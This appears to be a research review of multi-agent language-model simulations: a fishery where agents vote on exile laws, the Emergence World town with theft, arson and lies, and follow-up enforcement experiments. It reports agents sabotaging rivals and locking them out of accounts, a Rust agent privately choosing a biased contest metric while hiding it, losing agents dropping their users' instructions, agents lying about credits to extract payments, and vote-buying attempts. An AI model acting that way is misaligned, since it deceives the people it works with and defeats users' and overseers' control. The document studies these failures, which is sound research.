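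The experiment set the level of scarcity, so scarcity caused the much lower survival rates in the last two rows. The agents still passed laws when resources were scarce, approving 22.7 percent of proposals under strain and 23.6 percent under fatal scarcity, compared with 26.5 percent under abundance. But a lake of 56 can't feed five agents, even with a catch limit that would protect a lake of 100.

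### Laws that fail at the vote

Across the three levels, agents made 2,171 valid proposals. Nearly all were of four types.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile that depends on a condition not yet met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

This is a deadlock over a single question: the agents pass other laws but can't agree on who should leave.

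About 98 percent of exile laws named no agent and selected members by a rule, such as their position in a list. The agent that wrote the law often learned who would be exiled only from the test run. In the votes under fatal scarcity without extended reasoning, agents supported their own exile laws 66 percent of the time when the test run removed only others, and 19 percent of the time when it removed the agent that wrote the law.

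Of the 118 laws under fatal scarcity that named victims, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once, although a full lake could feed four. This harshness gave voters some reason to reject them, though removing one agent might not have been enough once the stock had fallen. But voters also rejected all but one of the 27 laws that would have removed a single agent.

They also passed one of the 91 proposals. An agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed removing four of the five members, including itself, and three of the four it would remove voted for it. Among groups with ordinary lawmaking, only this one survived fatal scarcity without starvation. A comment in the law's code described a fair lottery, but the code ranked members by length of service.

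### Removing an agent now or later

To find out why conditional exile laws passed more often, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and put different versions to voters outside the game. The law limits catches when fish are scarce and removes any agent that still can't meet its needs. One version took effect at once, and the ballot named the victim. Voters approved it 8 percent of the time. In another version, the removal would happen only once the stock fell to 10 fish, and voters approved it 55 percent of the time. Harmless versions, which raised the selected agent's catch limit instead of removing it, had approval rates of 60 and 63 percent.

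A follow-up experiment separated the effect of naming the victim from the effect of delay.

| Approval | Removal at once | Removal if the stock falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim not named | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| Victim named | 9.3% | 33.0% |

Delay had a larger effect than naming. Naming mattered mostly when the voter was the one named. For the delayed law, naming cut approval of the voter's own removal from 54 to 15 percent, but approval of another agent's removal only from 56 to 51 percent.

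Most of the voters mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so they hadn't simply missed what the delayed law would do. Showing them the full code instead of the summary lowered approval of both versions, but 35 percent still approved the delayed one, compared with 4 percent for the other.

A delayed removal may never happen, however, so it is reasonable to object to it less. In the live games, agents passed 66 exile laws whose ballots named no victim, and only 24 of these were in runs that later removed someone. The delay also makes this law nearly useless for saving the group, because 10 fish can feed only one agent for a round. Early exile seems to work better. All seven runs that first removed a member in the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six whose first removal came in the seventh round or later. These samples are small, and groups that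 acted early may have been better off to begin with.

### Extended reasoning, a dictator and a reserve

Rehm tried three changes under fatal scarcity. One let the models reason at length before they proposed laws and made decisions. Another gave a single agent the power to enact laws without a vote. The last put 100 fish in the treasury at the start.

| Fatal scarcity | Survival without starvation | Average survivors | Exile laws passed | Laws passed per run |
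|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 | 5 of 147 | 3.7 |
| With extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 | 47 of 156 | 10.6 |
| Dictator | 15.0% | 0.47 | 32 of 32 | 3.3 |
| With a reserve | 27.5% | 1.40 | 5 of 49 | 5.0 |

Extended reasoning and the reserve each produced 11 successes in 40 runs. Every group that succeeded with extended reasoning had expelled members, while ten of the 11 that succeeded with the reserve kept all five agents. At its lowest capacity, the lake falls seven fish short each round, or at most 84 over the whole game, so a reserve of 100 can cover the shortage. The agents then only had to agree on how to share the fish.

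The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the reserve, and groups on five of the eight models never avoided starvation. Agents on GPT-5.4 Nano proposed no laws. A reserve therefore makes the political problem easier, but the agents still need a working legislature.

Under dictators, every exile law took effect, but survival was not significantly higher than under majority vote, which suggests that voting was not the only obstacle. The dictators enacted slightly fewer laws and didn't use extended reasoning, so the test doesn't show what a more capable dictator could do.

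Reasoning helped in the fishery, where it can help agents work out that five of them can't live on 28 fish. In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, by contrast, some reasoning models became free-riders.

### Misbehavior or refusal to harm

An agent that votes against exile breaks no rule. Greedy fishing was also rare in Rehm's runs. A single agent took more than the whole group's sustainable catch in at most about 1 percent of harvests. Most of the starvation under fatal scarcity therefore happened without theft or individual greed. It could have come from agents refusing to harm others, protecting themselves, or both.

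Rehm tested these motives with a simpler law that removed one named agent. The ballot described the state of the lake and whether all five agents could survive. Some ballots began with a note about values or consequences. Without a note, agents approved their own removal 4 percent of the time under abundance and 34 percent under fatal scarcity. Approval under fatal scarcity fell to 2.5 percent when a note told agents to put their own survival first, and rose to 91 percent when a note praised sacrifice for the community. The note praising sacrifice also promised a reward for it, so the increase may not be due to a sense of duty alone.

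Concern for the victim explains only part of the voting. Across all three levels of scarcity, agents approved removing another agent half the time. A note that the victim would not survive lowered approval by 10 percentage points, while a note that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning lowered it by 28 points. Agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90 percent of ballots in every condition, so these concerns did little to determine how they voted.

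But in the live games, agents whom an exile law would have spared voted for it only 18 percent of the time, even though they would have gained from having fewer agents to feed. Self-protection can't explain those votes. The agents may have been unwilling to harm the others or may not have realized that the lake couldn't feed everyone. The simpler ballot, which spelled out the arithmetic, got much more support. Under fatal scarcity, seven of the models approved the removal on 34 of 70 ballots without extended reasoning and on 53 of 70 with it. So some of the starvation in the live games probably happened because agents didn't understand their situation.

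The result is better described as a collective failure than as misbehavior. Making agents more willing to expel each other would be a risky fix, because if agents will expel a member whenever they believe it is necessary, a liar can use the vote to remove anyone. In a separate test under abundance, Rehm gave agents on Qwen 3.5 Flash a fake official correction claiming that fish were scarce and that the victim had agreed to leave. Approval of the removal rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37 of 40.

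### Scarcity and misconduct

Rehm's game shows that scarcity can make an institution fail even when its rules are perfectly enforced. It can't show whether agents start to steal after such a failure, because the game doesn't let them steal.

Studies without a voting institution give mixed evidence on whether scarcity itself leads to misconduct. In the simulated businesses of *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents that were low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a message that the study classed as misaligned. When a panel of three judges labeled the messages, the odds ratio was 1.10, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. When *The Energy Society* (2026) halved the number of jobs that agents could do to earn energy, agents on larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, but three agents on small models lasted to the end.

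*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) raised the cost of staying alive for 16 agents. At the most extreme cost level, they all stopped trading and the game ended after five turns. Attacks didn't become more frequent as costs rose, with about 1.3 per turn at the lowest cost in the main series and slightly under 1 at the highest, partly because fewer agents were left alive. Most cost levels had only one run.

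### Constitutions without punishment

Agents may also avoid passing sanctions much milder than exile. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared constitutions that agents wrote for themselves with constitutions from an automated search. In one test, six agents played a public goods game in which any player could spend a token to take three from another. Every ten rounds, the agents could propose amendments and pass them by majority vote. In the automated search, a language model outside the game repeatedly revised a constitution to raise its score for wealth, survival and lack of conflict.

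The search produced a constitution that told agents to contribute all their tokens and to punish anyone who didn't. It scored 0.47, compared with 0.38 for the agents' own constitutions and 0.33 with no constitution. In 30 runs across this game and two others, the voting agents never proposed costly punishment. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to punish its own members.

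Their evidence for reluctance is weaker than it looks. One rule they give as typical of the agents' constitutions is a 5 percent penalty for contributing too little, so the agents had evidently thought of sanctions, although the rule didn't assign anyone to collect the penalty. The search's instructions also included the scoring formula, which the agents' prompts did not spell out. And the search's constitution required full contributions as well as punishment, so the higher score can't be credited to punishment alone.

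Rules written by the agents did adapt better when the game changed. When each contributed token was worth only 0.75 tokens to the group, contributing reduced total wealth. The constitution from the search still required full contributions and scored 0.48, while the agents' own constitutions scored 0.54.

### Elected leaders

Groups can also elect a leader instead of voting on each rule. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to the original GovSim fishery. In each of six cycles, four candidates each proposed a plan and the other agents voted. The winner's plan guided the group, but each agent still decided how much to catch. The candidates had different instructions about how much to value their own catch and everyone else's.

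Across three models, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6 percent longer than groups without leaders and caught 55.4 percent more fish in total. For GPT-4o in groups of eight, the choice of leader mattered a great deal.

| Leader | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Total catch | Equality of catches (1 is equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 118 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 179 | 0.79 |
| Permanent, told to value the group | 5.8 | 221 | 0.97 |
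| Permanent, told to outdo the others | 1.1 | 101 | 0.78 |

A permanent leader who valued the group did better than elected leaders, so elections were not necessary for success. Elections helped because they usually kept bad leaders out. Voters favored candidates who cared about the group, and the most competitive candidates often received no votes.

The groups with elections differed from the leaderless groups in more than having a leader. Half the members of each group with elections were candidates, some of whom were instructed to put others first and so took few fish, while the leaderless groups had only neutral members. The leader could also see exactly what everyone had caught and reported on it to the group, which added a form of monitoring. Faulkner and colleagues could measure how much the vote itself contributes by keeping the same candidates but choosing the winner by lot.

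### A tournament between rivals

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents created an institution without being asked to. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Their tasks were incompatible, and they had no procedure for settling the conflict.

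Agents on every model tested soon began to sabotage one another. They wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and some locked the others out of their accounts. None of the runs included an institution, and the outcome depended heavily on the model. Of 120 episodes with Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

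In several of the Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a tournament and let the fastest version of the program win. In the example Anthropic describes, the agent working in the language Rust proposed the contest. In its private reasoning, it expected Rust to win and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Rust agent won, and the other two gave up their claims to the program.

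This differs from a captured enforcer because the agents followed the agreed rule, and the bias was in the choice of rule. An observer who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong.

The tournament ended the sabotage, but the two losing agents also dropped their users' instructions. Those users had no say in the contest or its rules. In many of the other truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene, which left the choice of language to people.

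## The Emergence World simulation: ten agents, a constitution and no enforcement

Agents in Rehm's fishery could not break the laws they passed, because the software enforced every one. In Emergence World, agents can steal, punch one another and burn buildings, and no official stops or punishes them. Emergence AI, which built the simulation, ran it with each of four language models and then with a mixture of them. The number of crimes ranged from zero to several hundred across these runs.

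### Life in the town

Each agent has four needs, scored from 0 to 100: energy, knowledge, self-care and influence. Recharging energy costs credits. Agents earn credits every few days at a monument called Victory Arch, where they pitch their recent achievements and vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits to each other.

An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the town voted to remove it. The power to remove agents gave residents one sanction that worked, unlike complaints to the police. A language model called the Town Hall Administrator carried out every proposal that won 70 percent of the vote. Proposals could change the constitution, move credits, or create or remove an agent. The proposer counted as a vote in favor, so in a town of ten, a proposer and six others could have expelled a thief.

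None of the constitution's five articles mentions theft, violence or arson. They mostly tell agents to take part in public life and to produce things that others can check. Article 2 makes silence a violation of civic duty, whereas Article 3 permits silence but condemns stagnation. The bans on crime appear in two remarks in the prompt, about violence and theft, and in the descriptions of the tools for punching, stealing and arson. The prompts and constitution printed in the paper contain no rules against deception or hoarding, although Akkil and colleagues write that agents had explicit rules against both. Elsewhere, they treat deception as breaking no explicit rule.

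Other parts of the prompt encouraged aggression. The prompt offered agents influence for punching and intimidation, and a section headed "bias toward action" warned that empty talk and passive observation would reduce their energy and influence. The description of the arson tool told agents to use it only if "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which invites a model to act out a story.

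Some agents' instructions encouraged conflict. Anchor, officially the conflict mediator, was told to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was told to take what it could and use information as leverage. Flora, the resource strategist, was told to use its resources to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals". Akkil and colleagues deliberately included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas and see what agents would do.

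### Five towns with the same rules

The crime totals below come from a post by Akkil and colleagues on the company's website, and the other figures come from their paper. The last column counts lies they confirmed against the town's records.

| Model | Survivors, out of 10 | Crimes | Voting | New articles | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor | 32 | 18 |
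| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate turnout, 55–85% in favor | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | Few proposals, mostly approved | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | No votes | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | Most votes of any town, about 55% in favor | 15 | 12 |

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, a rule that public claims must be testable, and reputation scores. The prompt had told them not to vote for everything, but they voted for nearly everything. Akkil and colleagues classify any approval rate above 85 percent as rubber-stamping.

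In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor punched back. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits. Five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the released logs and concluded that the Grok agents seem to have died from lack of energy, in some cases while they still had credits to spend. Grok's version of the agent Mira, for example, held about 15 credits when it announced that it was dying and begged for one, and it never recharged. A punch cannot kill in this town. The fighting may have distracted agents from looking after themselves, but the extinction is not evidence that crime destroyed the town.

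The Gemini and Grok towns both averaged about 46 crimes per day, if the Gemini total is spread over 15 days and the Grok total over four. But the Grok agents started faster. After five calendar days, an automated classifier had flagged 399 acts in the Grok town and 167 in the Gemini town. All ten Gemini agents survived to the end, so the town never expelled an offender, even though its legislature worked well enough to add 12 articles to the constitution. Rehm's agents were similarly reluctant to expel anyone by vote.

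In the GPT-5-mini town, agents made proposals but nobody voted on them, and the agents died because they neglected to keep themselves alive.

The GPT-5-mini town had few crimes even though its self-government failed, while the Gemini town had many despite a working legislature. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the failure of self-government led agents to commit crimes. Five towns are too few to estimate a correlation, but these two show that a working legislature does not guarantee order and that agents do not always turn to crime without one.

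### The mixed town, day by day

The mixed town had two agents on Claude (Kade and Lovely), two on GPT-5-mini (Horizon and Spark), three on Grok (Genome, Anvil and Blackbox) and three on Gemini (Anchor, Flora and Mira). The company reported a breakdown in governance only in this town, so the order of events there matters most.

The best daily record comes from the classifier, a Gemini model that checked every logged action for violence, theft, arson, deception and hoarding. It is only a rough guide to crime because it also flagged failed attempts, lies, and notes in which an agent recalled an earlier crime. Day 1 below is March 29, 2026.

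| Dates | Flagged acts per day | Events with a known date |
|---|---|---|
| March 29–31 (days 1–3) | 10 | |
| April 1–5 (days 4–8) | 26 | Flora burns three buildings on day 4 |
| April 6–7 (days 9–10) | 45 | Kade threatens Flora once and steals from it twice on day 10 |
| April 8 (day 11) | 162 | |
| April 9–12 (days 12–15) | 47 | Flora burns 12 buildings on day 12 |
| April 13–14 (days 16–17) | 1.5 | |

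The dates of the deaths are less clear. According to the company's post, crime rose steeply until April 8 and then leveled off at 352, "when 7 of the agents died". In *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, the Euronews reporter Desmarais took this to mean that crime leveled off once the seven were dead.

But other details in the paper don't fit with the crime wave ending on April 8. Flora burned 12 buildings on April 9 (day 12). The same day, Lovely published a statistical study of aggression that covered five agents. Lovely also built a five-column monument to agents that had died. This suggests but doesn't prove that about five agents were dead by April 9 and that the last two died later. The classifier's daily count stayed high through April 12 and then fell almost to zero. Whichever date is right, crime stopped rising around the time that most of the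 population was gone.

By the time only three agents were left, the town was trying to recruit new residents. Kade and Lovely wrote a welcome letter to a new resident called Lux. The town had passed a proposal to create Lux, and the town hall had marked it as implemented, but Lux never appeared.

### Mira, Flora and the breakdown in governance

Mira and Flora, both running on Gemini, listed each other as romantic partners. The Indian news site ThePrint reported that they were upset by the town's broken governance and set fire to the town hall, the seaside pier and an office tower. According to the company's post, Mira later cast the decisive vote for its own removal after "a breakdown in governance and relationship stability". In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

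The dated events give little support to the story's suggestion that agents turned to arson because their institutions had failed them. Flora was burning buildings by day 4, and the number of flagged acts rose gradually over the first ten days before the one sudden jump on day 11. A political breakdown could have contributed to that jump, but it could explain the first fires only if it began very early.

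The company's post also doesn't define the breakdown or say when it happened. The approval rate of about 55 percent is an average for the whole run, so it can't show when agents stopped agreeing. Voting had not stopped altogether, because removing Mira required a 70 percent majority.

Mira's vote could have been decisive only if other agents had cast most of the votes needed, so the town expelled Mira as much as Mira chose to leave. The paper counts 102 violations by Mira. If the others voted to remove Mira for those violations, this was a rare case of the town punishing an offender. The company's post describes the case as a voluntary termination and doesn't give the grounds for the proposal.

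Crime may also have damaged the government, since a fire at the town hall suspends voting. Deaths also make agreement harder. If the 70 percent rule applies to living agents, a town of three needs all three votes, because two out of three is only 67 percent.

Bad governance and crime could therefore each have caused the other later in the run, but crime came first. The Gemini-only town is another reason to doubt that bad governance led Mira and Flora to commit arson. Agents on the same model committed hundreds of crimes there, despite approval rates that Akkil and colleagues consider healthy and no reported breakdown.

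### Why the totals are 352 and 237

The company's post reports 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. Neither source explains the difference.

The most likely reason is that they count different acts. In the project's GitHub description, Akkil and colleagues include intimidation in their crime measure. The paper's definition covers only successful punches, thefts and arson. If the post used the broader definition, its totals for the Gemini and Grok towns may also include threats.

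This explanation doesn't account for everything. The paper attributes three violations to Kade, one of them a threat, so the 237 include at least one act of intimidation. It also gives two figures for Flora's fires, 28 in the breakdown by agent and 56 in its account of the arson campaign. Failed attempts or duplicate records might explain the gap. Neither total is precise, but the main pattern in the breakdown is too strong for these details to change it.

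| Agent | Model | Counted violations | Of which fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Gemini | 114 | 28 |
| Mira | Gemini | 102 | 25 |
| Blackbox | Grok | 9 | 0 |
| Horizon | GPT-5-mini | 4 | 0 |
| Anchor | Gemini | 3 | 2 |
| Kade | Claude | 3 | 0 |
| Spark | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 |
| Anvil | Grok | 1 | 0 |
| Genome | Grok | 0 | 0 |
| Lovely | Claude | 0 | 0 |

### Whether the lack of enforcement caused the crimes

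The police were idle in all five towns, so their inaction cannot explain why one town had no crimes and another had 683. But the lack of enforcement may still have been necessary for the crimes to occur. Perhaps the Gemini agents would have behaved well if the police had acted on complaints, while the Claude agents needed no police. Akkil and colleagues could have tested this by running the Gemini town again with working police. Hyland-Wood and colleagues later added enforcement to their rebuilt version of the town, but they used Grok agents.

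The violations in the mixed town suggest that differences between agents mattered. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 counted violations, or 91 percent. The other eight agents lived under the same idle police and committed the remaining 21. If the absence of punishment were enough to produce crime, more than two of the ten agents should have committed violations often.

The model may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. Both main offenders ran on Gemini, and Akkil and colleagues add that Kade, in the same role, broke rules in 0.07 percent of its actions on Claude in the mixed town but in 3.6 percent on Grok in the Grok town. But Anchor also ran on Gemini in the mixed town, had a role that called for conflict, and committed only three violations. Some of the difference between Anchor and Flora must come from their roles, relationships, lifespans, or chance. The mixed town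 tried only one assignment of models to roles, so its results can't separate these factors.

A high crime count may also reflect how closely a model follows its role. If the role calls for conflict, a model that follows it closely will start fights, while another may give more weight to the remark that violence is criminal. The prompts could therefore still be a cause even though all the towns had the same ones, because each model may respond to them differently. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who used mostly the same prompts, decided not to treat the crimes in their own town as a failure of the model because the crimes were "moves in a game".

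The crimes also fit poorly with the idea that agents offended for gain. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found in the logs that crime brought the offender nothing of value and that an agent's influence score had no effect on anything. A theft did move credits, but some agents let their credits go unused. In Becker's model, someone with nothing to gain from a crime won't commit it even without a penalty. The agents may have pursued influence only because the prompt described it as a need. A fine might not discourage such an agent unless the prompt also gave it a reason to care about fines.

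Kade's crimes are the best evidence that useless police can lead an agent to break rules. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, it committed three in 4,122 actions, all against Flora on day 10. By then, Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice.

Kade's thefts were crimes, but they also punished an agent that had broken the rules. A victim with no court to turn to may punish the offender, and an observer will then count this as another crime. People do this too, and working police give them less reason to. The punishment didn't deter Flora, who burned 12 buildings two days later. Still, such punishment accounts for only three of the 237 violations in the mixed town, and Akkil and colleagues don't report whether Kade tried the police first.

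In the Grok town, retaliation may have played a larger part. Akkil and colleagues describe chains of punches, threats and thefts that continued until the end. An effective court might have broken these chains by giving victims another way to respond, but agents instructed to seek conflict might have kept fighting anyway. The town had no court, so we can't tell from its logs which would have happened.

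### What ended the crime wave

Crime in the mixed town may have leveled off because the offenders were no longer there. Mira had committed 43 percent of the counted violations, and its removal would have ended those regardless of what the other agents had learned. This explanation is simpler than the ones Akkil and colleagues suggest, which are that the behavior had run its course or that the agents had developed some restraint.

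Akkil and colleagues don't name the three survivors. Kade and Lovely were probably two of them, since they wrote the welcome letter when three agents remained. Together they committed three violations in the entire run. With two such agents among the last three, violations would fall even without a new norm.

Akkil and colleagues would need crime rates for the same agents before and after the plateau to show that the agents had become more restrained, because total crime can also fall when a town loses agents. The same problem affects their suggestion that mixing models might limit the worst outcomes. The mixed town had fewer crimes than the Gemini town, but it also lost seven agents while the Gemini town lost none.

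### Lies in the town without crimes

The Claude town had no thefts, punches or fires, but it had more confirmed lies than any other town. Typically, an agent told several neighbors that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent one, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. Every agent's prompt roughly indicated how rich the others were, so neighbors had some chance of spotting the lie.

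Akkil and colleagues found these lies by checking the classifier's flags against payments, votes and other records. They confirmed 18 lies about credits in the Claude town. They set aside another 11 flags because they came from declared experiments, in which agents spread claims they knew to be false to see whether others would believe them. The Claude agents' laws on testable claims rewarded such experiments, so in these cases the deception resulted from a functioning institution.

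The figure of 18 overstates the Claude town's dishonesty. The same lie told to five neighbors counted five times, and all 29 flags came from about six episodes. The Claude town also had all its residents for the whole run. The Grok town had four confirmed lies in about four days, a daily rate close to the Claude town's.

None of the Claude flags came before April 7, more than a week into the run, so a one-week test would have recorded no crimes or lies in the town. The lies show that order in the Claude town wasn't complete. Its agents avoided the acts the prompts called criminal, but some cheated in ways that no published rule forbade and no tool description warned against.

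The audit also shows that automated policing could be unreliable. Across all the towns, the classifier flagged 81 acts as deception. At least 14 were not deception, and another 17 were impossible to verify. Some of the false alarms were honest reports of real thefts and fires, so a police force that acted on the classifier without further checks would have punished truthful witnesses.

Even the checked results need some caution. The paper lists a mixed-town agent's claim about Lux, a resident who didn't exist, as confirmed misinformation. But the town hall had marked Lux's creation as implemented, so an agent that trusted the official record could have repeated the claim in good faith.

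Agents often tried to corrupt the voting but almost never succeeded. In the Grok town, they offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues confirmed only two traded votes and no completed bribes. One of those votes was traded for a payment that the recipient later returned. Corruption is therefore a poor explanation for why government failed in these towns.

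### Normative drift

Akkil and colleagues use the term normative drift for an agent's tendency to adopt the behavior of those around it. They compare how often each model broke the rules in the mixed town and among agents running the same model, and conclude that safety depends partly on the population an agent lives in.

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town | Violations per 100 actions, single-model town |
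|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Grok | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude | 0.04 | 0 |

Akkil and colleagues suggest that the large fall for Grok occurred because most of the agents in the mixed town behaved well and their norms restrained the Grok agents. But the Grok town's figure covers all ten roles, including Anchor, which was instructed to seek conflict, while the mixed town's Grok figure covers only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox. A fair comparison would use the same three roles in both towns.

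Even if those three did behave better in the mixed town, they may not have adopted the other agents' norms. Violence in the Grok town spread through retaliation. A Grok agent among neighbors that seldom hit back would have fewer fights to continue, even if its own readiness to fight were unchanged. This effect of the population would still matter for safety, but it would disappear as soon as a more aggressive neighbor arrived.

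The company's post claims more about Claude than the data support. It describes Claude agents that adopted theft and intimidation when they lived with other models, and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. ThePrint reported that a Reddit user who claimed to be on the team also wrote that the Claude models stole and intimidated. In the logs, only one of the town's two Claude agents, Kade, did this, on one day, to an agent that had burned its home. That behavior is closer to revenge than to a new norm. Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed no violations. Neither told a confirmed lie in that town, though Claude agents had done so in their own town.

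The GPT-5-mini figures are based on five violations in one town and two in the other, too few to show a change in either direction. The difference for Gemini is small and could be due to the choice of roles.

All these figures are also averages over a whole run. If an agent drifts, it should start out behaving as it does among agents running the same model, then change as it interacts with agents running other models. Akkil and colleagues could look for this in their logs by plotting each agent's violations by day. A stronger test would put one Claude agent among nine Gemini agents, rotate the roles and repeat the run many times.

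Akkil and colleagues argue that developers should test models in the kinds of mixed populations where they will operate, as well as alone. This recommendation is better supported than the claim of drift. Kade's case supports it whether the agent learned a norm or took revenge, because Kade did something in the mixed town that no test in the Claude town would have revealed.

### Criticism and replies

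Hyland-Wood and colleagues object that five towns, one per condition, are not enough to separate patterns from chance. Akkil and colleagues had run each version several times and published one representative run of each. They say that the numbers varied but that each town kept its general character. This partly answers the objection, because a difference between no crimes and 683 is unlikely to be luck if it persisted across runs. But they didn't publish the number of runs or the range of results, and in the rebuilt town three runs with identical rules had between 0 and 33 crimes. The details of the mixed town, including Mira's removal, Kade's revenge and the plateau, come from a single run.

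The choice of models is another limitation. Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models because running ten agents for 15 days on each company's best would have cost too much. They describe the four models as matched by cost, but the match is loose, since Claude Sonnet is a mid-range Anthropic model and GPT-5-mini is a reduced version of a larger one. The GPT-5-mini agents' failure to stay alive could reflect limited ability and have little to do with how OpenAI's models treat rules.

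Akkil and colleagues say the study doesn't rank models, but much of the press coverage treated it as a ranking. Fortune's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) called Claude the safest in its headline. The Claude town had the fewest crimes but also the most confirmed lies, and one town's record under one set of prompts is weak evidence for a general claim about safety.

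Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported the company researchers' view that agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The company's own data contradict this for the Grok agents, who were fighting within hours, though it might apply to the Claude agents, whose lies appeared late.

The paper describes crime in the Gemini town as rising in nearly a straight line for the whole run, and flagged acts in the mixed town climbed for ten days before the jump. These gradual rises count against the post's related claim that agent societies hit tipping points, where coordination takes hold or collapses, rather than declining gradually. Granovetter's model shows that such sudden changes are possible, but operators who watched either town would have had more than a week of warning.

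Outsiders can check some of this because the company released its prompts and logs, but they can't run the original town again. Hyland-Wood and colleagues asked for the software that runs it on October 30, 2026, and had no answer when they finished their paper a month later. The Grok model used in the study has also been retired. The agents had access to live news, weather and the internet, so even the original software would not reproduce the same conditions unless someone switched those feeds off.

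In the GitHub description, Akkil and colleagues announced a second season with larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4. This would address the criticism that the models were cheap, but to show what enforcement does, some of the towns would also need police who acted on complaints.

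## Controlled experiments that add punishment or prevention to the same town

In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues reported experiments that ran the same town with and without working police, to test what police would have changed in Emergence World. They used a rebuilt town called CoordX World, where every agent runs on a Grok model. In some runs nobody enforces the rules, as in the original. In others, either an offender is penalized if someone successfully reports the crime, or the software blocks the crime. In the three studies covered here, the software that judges reports and blocks crimes applies the rules faithfully.

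### A smaller and faster town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues copied the released prompts, profiles and constitution, mostly word for word. Where the published material left out a rule, they took it from the original logs or chose a value themselves. Their town has ten agents, 25 places and 39 tools, compared with more than 40 places and 120 tools in the original. The town runs for only two or three simulated days, so they made the time-based rules five times faster. An agent's energy falls from 100 to zero in six simulated hours, and the agent dies after ten hours at zero. Each living agent gets one turn an hour.

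In the first two pilot runs every agent died from lack of energy, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues added paid work shifts. From Study 2 on, they also rewarded crime. Punching or intimidating someone earned an agent 80 points of influence, which raised its wages, and a theft could take up to 40 credits. They tried three sizes of reward in pilot runs, planning to use the smallest that produced at least ten crimes a day, and ended up using the largest. They therefore partly chose the amount of crime in the town, so only the differences between conditions are informative.

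They also counted intimidation as a crime, which Akkil and colleagues did not. Intimidation made up most of their total, so crime totals from the two towns are not comparable.

All three researchers helped design the enforcement system they were testing, which gives them an interest in the result. To limit its influence, they published their hypotheses and plans before the main runs of each study, reported every run, and released the code and logs. They also concede that simpler tools, such as an ordinary central log and a filter on each agent's actions, could have done the same job in these three studies. The results are therefore about punishing and blocking crimes in general, and don't show that this particular system is necessary.

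### Study 1: keeping a record and refusing crimes

Study 1 had seven versions of the town, each run three times for three days. In one version, the software kept a tamper-proof record of every action, but nobody used the record to stop or punish anything. In another, the software blocked all four criminal tools. The other five limited the number of each crime, with limits ranging from the rate at which Australians are victims of that crime to 100 times that rate.

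| Version of the town | Crimes per run (range) | Refused attempts per run | Average survivors, out of 10 | Runs that ended with fewer than five alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 12.3 (0–33) | 0 | 4.0 | 2 of 3 |
| Record only | 8.7 (3–20) | 0 | 4.0 | 1 of 3 |
| All crimes refused | 0 | 29.0 | 5.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Crimes limited to the Australian rate | 1.3 (1–2) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Limited to 10 times that rate | 7.0 (6–9) | 11.0 | 5.7 | 0 of 3 |
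| Limited to 30 times | 12.3 (0–31) | 24.7 | 5.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Limited to 100 times | 5.3 (1–13) | 0 | 4.0 | 2 of 3 |

The record alone made no clear difference, since the gap between 12.3 and 8.7 crimes is small compared with the spread among runs under the same rules. The prompts described each version accurately, so the agents had been told about the record. The original town also logged every action, and this didn't restrain its agents either.

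Crimes fell to zero when the software refused them, which confirms that the software worked but is little evidence of how the agents would behave. The agents still tried to commit crimes 87 times across the three runs, with 75 of those attempts in a single run. In one of the towns with limits, agents who used up their allowance of intimidation switched to punching. A list of forbidden actions therefore has to cover harmful alternatives as well as the most common offense.

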